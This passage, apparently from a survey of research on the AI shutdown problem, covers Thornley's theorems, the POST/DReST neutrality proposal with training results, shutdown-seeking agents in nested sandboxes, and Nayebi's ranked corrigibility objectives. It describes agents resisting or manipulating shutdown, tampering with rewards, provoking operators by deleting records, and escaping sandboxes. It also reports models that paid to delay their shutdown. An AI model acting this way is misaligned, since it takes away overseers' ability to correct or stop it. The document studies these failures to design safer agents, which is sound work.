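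In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad rejects the assumption that an agent's goals are chosen at random. He imagines somebody who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. The person could steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, but having these options does not make walking away unlikely, because the person has learned from experience not to steal. He argues that current AI systems also learn general features such as theft and danger, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

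In the example with nine recurrent states, suppose training makes each swapped goal only a hundredth as likely as the goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown. The agent then accepts shutdown with probability 1/1.09, or about 92%, even though nine of the ten goals would lead it to avoid shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice among the simplifying assumptions they would like later work to relax. CoinRun shows that training can fail to rule out a wrong goal. Thorstad accepts that models sometimes misjudge new situations and that developers might improve safety by including many more shutdown requests in training.

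Gunter and colleagues, including Krakovna, later considered small changes of setting instead of a complete break with training. They start with a setting in which every nearly optimal policy shuts down within N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar setting, policies that are close enough to optimal shut down within N + 1 steps, provided they do not "play dead". An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can escape. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change by their measure, yet it can leave the agent running forever. The designer also has to know the agent's reward function, which Krakovna and Kramar treat as unknown.

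### Thornley's three theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves how an agent will behave if its preferences meet certain conditions, rather than counting goals. The agent need not maximize expected utility, so his theorems cover more agents than the theorems of Soares and colleagues do.

His agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Each choice changes only the probability of a press, not what happens after a press or what happens if nobody presses.

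Suppose the agent rates staying unpressed at 10 and being pressed at 2. People press the button half the time if the agent leaves it alone, one time in ten if it tries to prevent a press, and nine times in ten if it tries to cause one. The three options are worth:

- leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
- prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2
- cause: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

The agent therefore tries to keep the button from being pressed. If it rated a pressed button at 10 and an unpressed one at 2, it would try to get the button pressed.

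The First Theorem reaches the same conclusion without numbers. In this setting, an agent that prefers to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers to be pressed will reliably try to cause one. The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
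- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It does not mind if probability shifts between two outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome that it prefers.

In the LessWrong discussion *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*, a commenter objected that people want to press the shutdown button when something goes wrong, not to keep the chance of pressing it constant. An agent could keep that chance constant by replacing the people with a random number generator. Thornley agreed that a constant chance would be the wrong aim in general. His theorem covers only situations where the agent can influence nothing except that chance.

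An agent with no preference about the button would escape the First Theorem. The Second Theorem limits how often an agent with complete preferences can lack a preference about the button. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Completeness rules out what philosophers call a preferential gap. For example, somebody choosing between two very different careers might prefer neither, and still prefer neither after one employer adds a small bonus. If they had been exactly indifferent, the bonus would have made them prefer that job.

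The Second Theorem applies to agents whose preferences are complete, transitive and, as in the First Theorem, independent of what other options they have. If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then it ranks everything it likes more than X above Y, and everything it likes less than X below Y.

In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and it prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. An agent that distinguishes good work from bad will often care whether somebody presses its shutdown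 button.

The Third Theorem is about patient agents, which will accept less now in return for more later. Trying to prevent a press of the shutdown button takes time and effort, but Thornley proves that a patient agent will in some cases give up something earlier to prevent or cause a later press. This holds if the agent's preferences also satisfy the conditions of the Second Theorem and depend only on how well it does at each step and when a press comes. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up.

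To prove this, he compares a run that continues with one that starts identically but ends in shutdown. Because the agent's preferences are complete, it either prefers one of these runs or is indifferent between them. If it prefers to continue, its patience means that it would like the continuing run even more with a small early loss and a larger gain after the point where the other run ends. By transitivity, it prefers this modified run to shutdown, despite the early loss. If it prefers shutdown, the same argument in reverse shows that it will accept a loss to be shut down. If it is indifferent, both results follow.

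Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent to an empty step before shutdown. It would then rather discover nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second than discover 50 facts and shut down at once, so it would give up all 50 to stay on. An agent patient enough to prefer 51 facts later to 50 now would give up the 50 even if it could discover only 51 by staying on.

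Usefulness therefore conflicts with shutdown in two ways. An agent that discriminates more finely between outcomes has more preferences about its button, and an agent that plans further ahead will sacrifice more to act on them. Thornley says only that his theorems "suggest" this behaviour in useful agents. The Third Theorem concerns how an agent ranks possible runs, and whether the agent ever gets the chance to give something up for a longer run depends on its surroundings.

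### Caring about the button itself

The third condition of the First Theorem looks the easiest to break, since developers could train an agent to dislike manipulating its button. If the agent with values of 10 and 2 deducted 5 for trying to prevent a press, it would value trying at 4.2 and leaving the button alone at 6.

Thornley does not think this can give developers real assurance, because the aversion might be too narrow, like the penalties for tampering that Soares and colleagues criticised. Developers could train against each method of manipulation in turn and still not know whether the agent had learned a general rule or just a list of methods to avoid. If it had learned a list, a patient agent would give up a lot to find a method that was missing from it.

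The aversion might also be too weak. An agent that behaved well in training might later discover a far more valuable opportunity. If staying unpressed were worth 100 instead of 10, leaving the button alone would be worth 51 and preventing a press 90.2, so a deduction of 5 would not change the agent's choice.

Thorstad argues that developers would have to train this specific aversion only if the agent were already inclined to ignore people's wishes. His example is his dog, which picks something up on a walk and prefers to eat it, but once asked to drop it, prefers to drop it and does. Thornley models an agent before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad adds a human who can make a request before the agent chooses, which could change the agent's choice in two ways.

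The request could change what the agent believes. Suppose it leads the agent to think that carrying on has a 20% chance of causing a disaster worth −50. Leaving the button unpressed is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, which is less than the 2 for having it pressed. Preventing a press is worth −1.6, not interfering 0, and causing a press 1.6. The agent therefore helps to shut itself down, as the First Theorem implies for an agent that prefers the button to be pressed. But this happens only if the request raises the agent's estimated chance of disaster above about 13%. An agent that is confident in its own judgement, or thinks its operator careless, may not revise its estimate that far. The same weaknesses limit deference in the off-switch game.

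The request could also change what the agent cares about. An agent that respects people's wishes may not usually mind whether it has touched its button, but may mind having touched it after somebody asked it to stop. It would then break the third condition without any special training about buttons. Such respect could cover more acts than a list of prohibitions would, but Thornley's worries about narrowness and weakness still apply, because developers cannot easily check how far it extends.

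Thorstad mainly objects to using these theorems to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. That argument works only if an agent would keep resisting shutdown when its actions are about to cause such a catastrophe and people have urgently warned it. Most goals that give any weight to human welfare would give the agent a strong reason to stop. The argument must therefore also assume that agents will care very little about people or be badly confused about what people want. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want, but an agent can fall well short of that standard and still stop when somebody warns it of a catastrophe.

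This is a strong objection to inferring extinction from the theorems, but it is less reassuring about ordinary failures. A request to stop a software agent halfway through a billing job gives no warning of disaster, and the agent may have good reason to think the job is worth finishing. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position. It argues that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but that the claim is more likely to predict the behaviour of agents that have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

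### Choosing an assumption to break

Thornley concludes from his theorems that confidence that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone should not exceed confidence that it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. A developer who is 70% sure that an agent violates one can be at most 70% sure that it will not interfere with the button. Violating a condition does not guarantee this, since an agent with muddled preferences might still disable the button.

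Thornley therefore looks for a condition that developers could train a useful agent to violate, so that the agent would stay safe to shut down. He finds no clear candidate. An agent that could not think one step ahead would be of little use, and one that did not prefer better chances could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. Developers might be able to train an agent with intransitive preferences, but he does not see how this would help. Armstrong's indifferent agents violate the condition that preferences must not depend on the available options, and they have the faults that Soares and colleagues found. The remaining condition is completeness. Thornley's later proposal, POST, drops it by removing preferences between runs of different lengths, with some loss of performance.

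A design can also avoid the First Theorem by working outside Thornley's setting, where the agent's choice affects only the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. In the off-switch game, the choice also affects which plans go ahead. A robot that defers is switched off mainly when its plan is bad, so the plans that go ahead are better than those it would carry out with the switch disabled. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this robot, even if it meets all six conditions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two approaches in a game where the machine can block or cause its own shutdown, and considers what changes when the machine can also defer.

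A designer can use the theorems to show why a proposal fails or to identify which assumption it drops. The theorems do not predict how a given model will behave, because they do not establish what it prefers or whether its preferences are stable enough to meet the theorems' conditions. In the experiment with maths problems, for example, a single added instruction greatly changed how often some models resisted shutdown. The theorems also do not apply to a system that cannot affect its own shutdown. Thornley's example is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that has no information that people can switch it off and could not stop them.

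If the agent does know, developers could make it less patient by rewarding early results more than late ones, although this would also make it less useful. They could also make the agent lose value by tampering with the button. Thornley thinks the important question here is whether, in practice, the agent will always lose more by manipulating the button than it gains. With values of 10 and 2, preventing a press gains the agent 3.2, so any larger loss is enough to deter it. If leaving the button unpressed became worth 100, the loss would have to exceed 39.2.

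## 2024 to 2026: Agents indifferent to how long they run, and agents that aim to stop

Thornley's theorems suggest giving up the assumption of completeness. Thornley outlined a way to do this in 2024, the "Incomplete Preferences Proposal", and supplied the main proofs in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025). POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is a possible run of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of same-length runs and none between runs of different lengths.

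Thornley says an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. When the fact-finding agent from his Second Theorem had complete preferences, it had to prefer one run to the other in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long one. Under POST, it has no preference in any of these pairs. It chooses at random even between 5 facts in a short run and none in a long one, although it always chooses 5 facts over 4 if both runs are short.

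### From POST to leaving the button alone

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs in a simple test would not necessarily resist shutdown half the time. Outside such a test, he says, an agent always chooses between lotteries, each of which gives every run length some probability. A competent agent never sets one of these probabilities to zero, because no later evidence could then raise it. Resisting and allowing shutdown therefore lead to the same possible run lengths with different probabilities, and POST leaves the agent free to prefer one lottery to the other.

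His argument that it will prefer to allow shutdown has four steps:

1. POST, together with three conditions that Thornley expects competent agents to meet, implies that the agent has preferences only between lotteries with the same possible run lengths.
2. An agent that lacks a preference between several outcomes will not pay to make some of them more likely. Suppose a shop gives you a free ice cream, with the flavour decided by a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours. You would not pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel.
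3. The agent therefore never pays to make some run lengths more likely than others. Thornley calls this Neutrality. More exactly, if one option is better than another for at least one run length and worse for none, the agent always chooses it.
4. If every way of resisting shutdown is costly in this sense, compared with some way of allowing it, the agent never resists. This step also assumes that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another that is available.

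Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a second step of production much more likely:

| | Paperclips if it stops after one step | Paperclips if it stops after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

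An agent that maximizes the average resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options within each column, finds that allowing shutdown is better in both, and allows it. This result holds even if the agent's goal is as badly wrong as the one here.

Thornley argues that resisting shutdown almost always uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the only off button. Blocking the button takes no extra resources, but people can no longer reach it. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

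The agent might also treat survival as evidence of its own power. Suppose an agent that resisted and is still running would conclude it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at the second step. Resisting is then better in the second column and worse in the first, so Neutrality does not settle the choice. Thornley expects such an agent to put little effort into resisting, and so rarely to succeed, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. This forecast about the agent's beliefs is not part of the proof.

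A neutral agent also won't spend resources to make shutdown more likely. If the wire to the shutdown button has corroded and repairing it would achieve nothing else, the agent won't spend resources on the repair, and neither will an agent with Armstrong's correction. A neutral agent also has no general reason to build helpers that people can stop. Thornley points out that the easiest helper to make is a copy of the agent, which would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent would not spend resources to hide a helper of another kind. Critics answer that a simple program that only makes money may be easier to build than a neutral one, and that it could do its damage before anyone noticed.

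### Useful work and reckless work

Neutrality alone doesn't determine whether an agent should invest. Suppose one plan earns its user $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 later. The second plan is better unless the agent stops early. Thornley therefore adds conditions that yield a stronger rule, Neutrality+. For each option, the agent adds up its expected utilities at every possible run length, without weighting them by probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. Here the first plan scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

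The designer can set how much a dollar in a short run counts relative to a dollar in a long one, so the agent can act as if early shutdown were rare or common. It always acts as if its own choices could not change the odds of shutdown. Thornley compares it to a person who is certain that nothing they do will affect when they die. Such a person would still save money, work towards long-term goals and avoid injury. A neutral robot can likewise wait for a gap in the traffic, because Thornley counts only a shutdown signal as shutdown, not a collision with a car.

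A person with that belief might also take terrible risks, and so might the agent. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. If it is still running at the next step, it earns another $100. Working leads to early shutdown 1% of the time and stealing 99% of the time, so the average earnings are

- work: 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 101 = 100
- steal: 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 102 = 3.

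The neutral agent steals, because 2 is more than 1 and 102 is more than 101. Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to count theft as a loss. That is a good answer if people can repair the damage from the first theft.

These agents also have the coin problem that Soares and colleagues found in utility indifference. Suppose an agent is about to receive news. If the news is bad, it will have a long run worth 2. If the news is good, a long run would be worth 5, but people will probably shut the agent down early, and the short run will be worth 2. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good. By Thornley's figures, the robot raises the average value of the long runs from 2.5 to 3.33 and leaves the short runs at 2, so the agent builds it if doing so takes few enough resources.

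Thornley stresses that the agent must commit to resisting in advance. Once the news has arrived, resisting is an ordinary case of changing its run length at a loss, which the agent does not do. Designers could therefore make advance commitments difficult or disadvantageous for the agent. But using a robot to fight off the operators is still resistance to shutdown, so the theorem does not guarantee that a neutral agent will never arrange such resistance.

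### Exploiting the gaps

A standard objection to incomplete preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose the fact-finding agent is due to discover 3 facts in a short run. A trader offers it 3 facts in a long run instead, and the agent may accept because it has no preference between runs of different lengths. The trader then offers 2 facts in a short run, and the agent may accept for the same reason, leaving it with 2 facts in a short run when it could have kept 3. If capable agents learn to avoid such losses by completing their preferences, Thornley's theorems will apply to them again.

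The agent can avoid the loss without filling in the gaps in its preferences by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After turning down 3 facts in a short run, it refuses 2 facts in a short run. It can still choose at random between short and long runs in every other situation.

Critics answer that this makes the agent's choices depend on its memory of past offers. They add that the same behaviour could be described as complete preferences over whole histories, including the offers the agent refused, so the incompleteness may be only a matter of description. Defenders accept that any behaviour can be described this way. But shutdown safety depends on whether the agent gives something up to change how long it runs, and describing its preferences differently does not change its behaviour.

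The trades above are between fixed run lengths, and Thornley thinks a deployed agent will never face such trades. He proves that under Neutrality+ the agent has complete preferences over the lotteries it does face. However, it violates another standard axiom, independence, which requires that mixing two options with the same third option does not reverse the agent's preference between them. There are also money pumps against agents that violate independence, and Thornley acknowledges that the threat of these might lead an agent to rewrite its own preferences. He expects rewriting to be difficult and to use a lot of resources. He also expects a neutral agent to do it in the way that uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

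### Training with DReST

Training has to produce an agent that chooses its run length at random. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for this, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent goes through the same small world many times in a row without remembering its earlier runs. In the ith run, a coin of value c earns it a reward of

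λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length as this one, k is the number of run lengths available, and m is the highest total coin value the agent could collect in a run of this length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m removes the advantage of long runs, because the best short run and the best long run both earn 1 before the discount, however many more coins the long one contains. The discount penalises repeating the same length. With λ = 0.9 and two run lengths, an agent that has made ten short runs in a row would get 0.9⁵ = 0.59 times the usual reward for another short run and 0.9⁻⁵ = 1.69 times the usual reward for a long one. An agent that remembered its earlier runs could alternate, but an agent without memory can vary the length only by choosing at random.

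Two scores measure the result. Write L for the run length and C for the value of the coins collected. The Neutrality score is

−Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l),

summed over the available lengths l. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The Usefulness score is

Σ Pr(L = l) × E[C | L = l] / max E[C | L = l],

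which is the share of the available coins that the agent collects on average, given the run length it has chosen. Thornley and colleagues proved that any policy that earns the most DReST reward over a series of two or more runs has the highest possible score on both measures. The simple agents that they trained, which stored what they learned in tables, learned to be both neutral and useful in a gridworld.

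In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones, using two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C. Each grid contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown by a few steps. The "default" agents received the value of each coin as their reward.

| Agent | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
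|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The default agents settled on one run length in every grid. The DReST agents also scored higher on Usefulness, by 11% with PPO and about 17% with A2C. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. With PPO, the default agents scored higher on the training grids (0.947 against 0.886), but their scores fell more on new grids.

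### Language models that can pay for more time

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of such grids. On 1,000 new descriptions, the fine-tuned model reached full Usefulness and a Neutrality score of 0.966. A model trained on the default reward always chose the long run with the larger coin.

These scores show that a model randomises when it picks a run length directly, but not that it refuses to give up anything for a better chance of a long run, which Thornley's argument about shutdown requires. In a further test, the model could influence a human overseer to delay its shutdown. In one example, doing so reduced the coins it collected from 21 to 8 if shutdown came early and from 46 to 30 if it came late, but made late shutdown so much more likely that the average rose from 23.5 to 24.5. The default model chose to influence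 the overseer in 91% of cases and the DReST model in 47%. A model that had learned to choose at random between any two options would do so in about 50% of cases, so this result is weak evidence of neutrality.

A later account of the work, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describes a better test with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training prompts offered a choice between runs with fixed outcomes, and the 500 test prompts a choice between lotteries. In one test prompt, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor and can use some of its time to make shutdown more likely to come late. Doing so lowers the speech's score by one point no matter when shutdown comes, but raises its average score from 6 to 6.5.

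| Model | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

If the models had simply learned to choose at random, these probabilities would have moved towards one half. They fell well below it, so the models had learned something closer to neutrality. But a neutral agent would never give something up to influence its shutdown, and a system that tries to influence its shutdown in nearly a quarter of its opportunities still needs supervision. The models also only answered questions about an imagined shutdown. A developer could claim from this that DReST training weakens a model's tendency to give something up for more time in written choices of this kind.

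Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that training an agent to satisfy POST reliably may be as hard as training it to want what people want. Thornley is optimistic because trainers can easily observe how long a run lasts, so they can reward the right behaviour accurately, and because a rule about run length is simple enough to carry over to new situations. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of training.

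### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up too much. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 3. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and collects 3. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and collects

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

Yet both agents get the full Usefulness score of 1. The neutral agent scores 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 3/3 = 1, and the ordinary agent scores 3/3 = 1. If the long run yielded 99 coins, the neutral agent would average 50 coins and the ordinary agent would get 99, but both would still score 1.

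Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he should not pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley had considered a similar case, in which a shady character offers to protect a parked car for $10 and the owner could refuse on the same grounds. He replies that this reasoning fails for the owner because the owner prefers an intact windshield to a smashed one. A POST agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Even if that makes the agent rational, the user still receives 2 coins instead of 3.

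Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would better match what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They chose the other measure because an agent could do well on expected coins only by always choosing the longer run, and an agent with that preference is liable to resist shutdown. They also cite Thornley's argument that a neutral agent in the wider world would act as if it cannot change when it is shut down, and that such an agent can still get a lot done. They plan to test this.

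Their answer works for jobs where someone else decides how long the agent runs. If the operator chooses the long run, the neutral agent collects all 3 coins. It works badly when the agent's conduct affects how long people let it run, as in the choice between working and stealing, where neutrality cuts average earnings from $100 to $3. Whether neutrality is worth this loss depends on how likely an ordinary agent is to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks existing arguments have overstated that likelihood.

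### Agents that want to be off

A designer could also make stopping the agent's goal, instead of removing its interest in when it stops. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an idealised learning agent for which death is equivalent to a state with zero reward forever. They showed that the agent avoids death if its rewards are positive and seeks death if they are negative. For example, an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step tries to keep running, but subtracting 1 from every reward makes it try to stop.

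Gunter and colleagues observe that an agent that aims to shut itself down is fairly safe but not very useful, since it does that instead of working. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025), and Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), look for ways to make such an agent useful. One is to offer it access to its off button as a reward for completing a task. Another is to put the button where only a dangerously capable agent could reach it. Conitzer adds a second goal, such as being helpful, for the agent to pursue if it cannot shut itself down.

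Conitzer describes two sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach, one inside the other. The agent starts in the inner one and communicates with people through a narrow channel, such as text messages. The off button lies just outside the inner sandbox. The builders make the outer sandbox as strong as they can, but keep the inner one weak enough that any capability that would worry them also lets the agent out of it. If they worry about unrestricted access to the web, they can set up a public web page that shuts the agent down when anyone visits it, and tell the agent the address. If they worry about manipulation, they can include puzzles about what other people are thinking, and make these easier to solve than manipulating a real person would be.

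The argument that this works is a conditional one, and it needs at least the following assumptions:

- Every dangerous capability gives the agent a quick route to the button, before it can use that capability for anything else.
- Pressing the button really ends the agent's operation. Otherwise the agent might gather resources to make sure that the press had worked.
- The agent does have shutdown as its main goal, and it prefers the button to any more destructive way of being off.
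- An agent too weak to reach the button does no serious harm while it pursues its second goal.

If an agent in this setup is dangerously capable, the first three assumptions imply that it shuts itself down before it does any damage. If it isn't, the fourth implies that it works safely. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the first assumption, because the builders have to foresee every dangerous capability and provide an exit for it. Conitzer accepts that they may misjudge some capabilities.

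He also considers the weaker claim that adding this safety valve to an AI system would do no harm. Even this claim has no general proof, because an agent more powerful than its makers intended might, by luck, have done a great deal of good if it had kept running. A proof would have to assume that people want every agent with worrying capabilities to be off, whatever good it might have done.

He also worries that an agent that has learned to complete every objective it receives might delay its shutdown until it had achieved its second goal, perhaps by making major changes to the world. People might come to depend on an agent for years before it reached the button. They might also restart the agent in a stronger inner sandbox after each shutdown, until the sandbox held an agent that they should have left off.

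The agent may also provoke people into shutting it down. Soares and colleagues raised this danger for agents that rate shutdown too highly, and here the high rating is deliberate. Suppose the agent values shutdown at 100, minus 1 for each day it has to wait, and its operator has promised to shut it down after a 30-day job. Doing the job is worth 70. If deleting the operator's customer records would make her shut the agent down today, deleting them is worth 100, so the agent deletes them.

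The sandboxes offer limited protection against this, because an agent needs little ability to delete a file it can already access or to type a threat. The operator could try to remove the incentive by refusing to shut the agent down when it misbehaves, but then she would have to leave it running when she most needs to stop it. A neutral agent does not create this dilemma, because it would not give anything up to hasten or delay its shutdown.

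## 2025: Ranked objectives with a proof, and what no checker can decide

An agent whose main goal is to be off may do damage to get itself switched off sooner. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* instead gives top priority to proposing an action and waiting for a human to answer. Three more safety objectives come next, followed by the agent's task. Nayebi proves that an ideal assistant with these objectives always defers in the off-switch game, whoever holds the switch. He also proves that no program can check every possible agent for corrigibility.

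### Five objectives in order

The setting is the partially observable off-switch game of Garber and colleagues, in which the human and the assistant may each know things that the other does not. In Nayebi's version the assistant can also send messages. It adds up five scores, each multiplied by a weight:

| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off |
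| 2. Access to the switch | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as it would be if the assistant had done nothing, and as low as −1 otherwise |
| 3. Truthfulness | +1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true, −1 if anything is false |
| 4. Low impact | 0 if a set of other measures stays where it would be if the assistant had done nothing, and as low as −1 otherwise |
| 5. Task | The ordinary payoff, between −B and B |

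The fourth objective adapts a method by Turner and two colleagues for discouraging side effects. The designer chooses what to measure, which might include whether the power supply still works.

Nayebi argues for separate objectives by proving that a single reward can go wrong. The agent in his proof can switch itself off and receive 0 at every later step, or rewrite its reward so that it receives more than twice the highest genuine reward forever. If the highest genuine reward is 10 per step, tampering might give 21, so an agent that maximizes its total reward tampers. This follows almost directly from the premises, and it does not prove that separate objectives solve the problem. The five-part assistant also adds its scores into one total, and it too would tamper if doing so raised that total higher than any other action could. It is protected because the safety objectives in that total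 outweigh the task, and because the low-impact measures can include one that penalises any change to the objectives.

### How the weights enforce the ranking

A strict ranking compares two plans on deference first, and on the next objective only if they tie. A weighted sum of the scores gives the same choices if the weights are far enough apart.

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that each objective runs from 0 to 1 and that 0.1 is the smallest difference that matters. Weights of 14,641, 1,331, 121, 11 and 1 are then enough. A difference of 0.1 in deference is worth 1,464.1, while the other four objectives together are worth at most

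1,331 + 121 + 11 + 1 = 1,464.

The same holds for the lower-ranked objectives, with 133.1 against 133, 12.1 against 12, and 1.1 against 1. As long as gains on the task are capped, none can make up for even the smallest lapse in a safety objective. The cap rules out what happened with Thornley's agent, which manipulated its button despite a fixed deduction for doing so once staying on was worth 100 instead of 10.

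The ranking becomes fragile when the agent has to learn its scores from examples. An error of 0.01 in the deference score changes the total score by about 146, while truthfulness, low impact and the task together contribute at most 133, and the task alone at most 1. If two plans are truly equal on the first two objectives but the learned score rates one of them 0.01 too high on deference, the agent chooses that plan, even if it involves lying and does the job badly.

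Wider gaps between the weights solve only part of this problem. With powers of 21 instead of 11, the top weight is 194,481. A real difference of 0.1 in deference then adds 19,448 to the total, while everything below it can add at most 9,724, so the agent still ranks the two plans correctly if each deference score is off by just under 0.025. But an error of 0.01 in deference now adds 1,945, while the last three objectives together can add at most 463. The wider gaps that keep lower objectives from outweighing deference also let smaller errors in deference outweigh those objectives. A designer therefore needs a separate error limit for each objective, with the strictest limits on the highest-ranked ones. With the original weights, a task difference of 0.1 counts only if the errors in the two deference scores differ by less than 0.1/14,641, or about 0.000007.

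### One round with exact scores

Theorem 1 covers a single round. It makes these assumptions:

- The task payoff always lies between −B and B.
- The assistant can always propose its action and wait, and waiting never damages the switch.
- If the human answers "off", the assistant shuts down.
- Each statement the assistant can make is definitely true or false, given the state of the world and what the assistant has observed.
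- Any low-impact penalty that is not zero is at least some fixed size c.
- The assistant computes all five scores exactly and finds the policy with the highest expected total.
- The weights w₁ to w₅ decrease in order and satisfy three conditions:

w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B × w₅

w₃ > w₄/2 + B × w₅

w₄ > (2B/c) × w₅

Under these assumptions, every optimal policy always waits for the human, leaves the switch as likely to work as before, tells no lies and minimizes its impact. Within those limits, it does as well as it can on the task.

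The proof replaces each forbidden choice with a permitted one and shows that the total rises. If B is 10 and c is 0.1, weights of 313, 203, 202, 201 and 1 meet the conditions. Waiting instead of acting raises the deference score by 2, which adds 626 to the total. In the worst case, the assistant that waits also lies, has the greatest possible impact and gets the worst task result, while the assistant that acts does none of this. These differences reduce the advantage of waiting by 404 + 201 + 20 = 625, so waiting still scores 1 higher. The second weight appears in none of the three conditions because the proof assumes that waiting leaves the switch alone.

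Theorem 1 assumes nothing about the human, and in slides from January 2026 Nayebi emphasises that it holds however the human behaves. In the original off-switch game, a robot that was 95% sure of its plan stopped asking a human who blocked 6% of good actions. Nayebi's assistant keeps asking her, and it would also defer to the toddler in the self-driving car. In Garber and colleagues' game, giving the human more information could make the robot defer less, but this doesn't happen with Nayebi's assistant. In their file-deletion example, the assistant can use the remedy they suggest, which is to ask every time and report which code it has.

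This robustness comes directly from the first objective, which rewards waiting for its own sake. The designer builds in deference explicitly, and the theorem confirms that nothing else in the total can override it. This result is useful, but it gives little guidance on how to give a real system such an objective.

The second objective penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, including repairs that raise it. If the wire to the button has already corroded, repairing it raises that chance from 0 to 1 and scores −1, the same as cutting a good wire. Nayebi explains that the objective preserves access to the switch rather than maximising it, to avoid rewarding an assistant for piling up options. But Soares and colleagues include a tendency to repair safety measures in their minimum conditions for corrigibility. Nayebi's framework instead follows the five requirements of their button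 model, which leave repairs out.

Truthfulness also leaves some room for influence. Among the true, low-impact messages, the assistant picks the one that leads to the best expected task score, given how the human will respond. If the task objective is mistaken, the assistant could choose the facts most likely to win approval for a bad action. Nayebi replies that the low-impact objective blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible results. How well it does so depends on the measures the designer chose.

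### When deferring does the human any good

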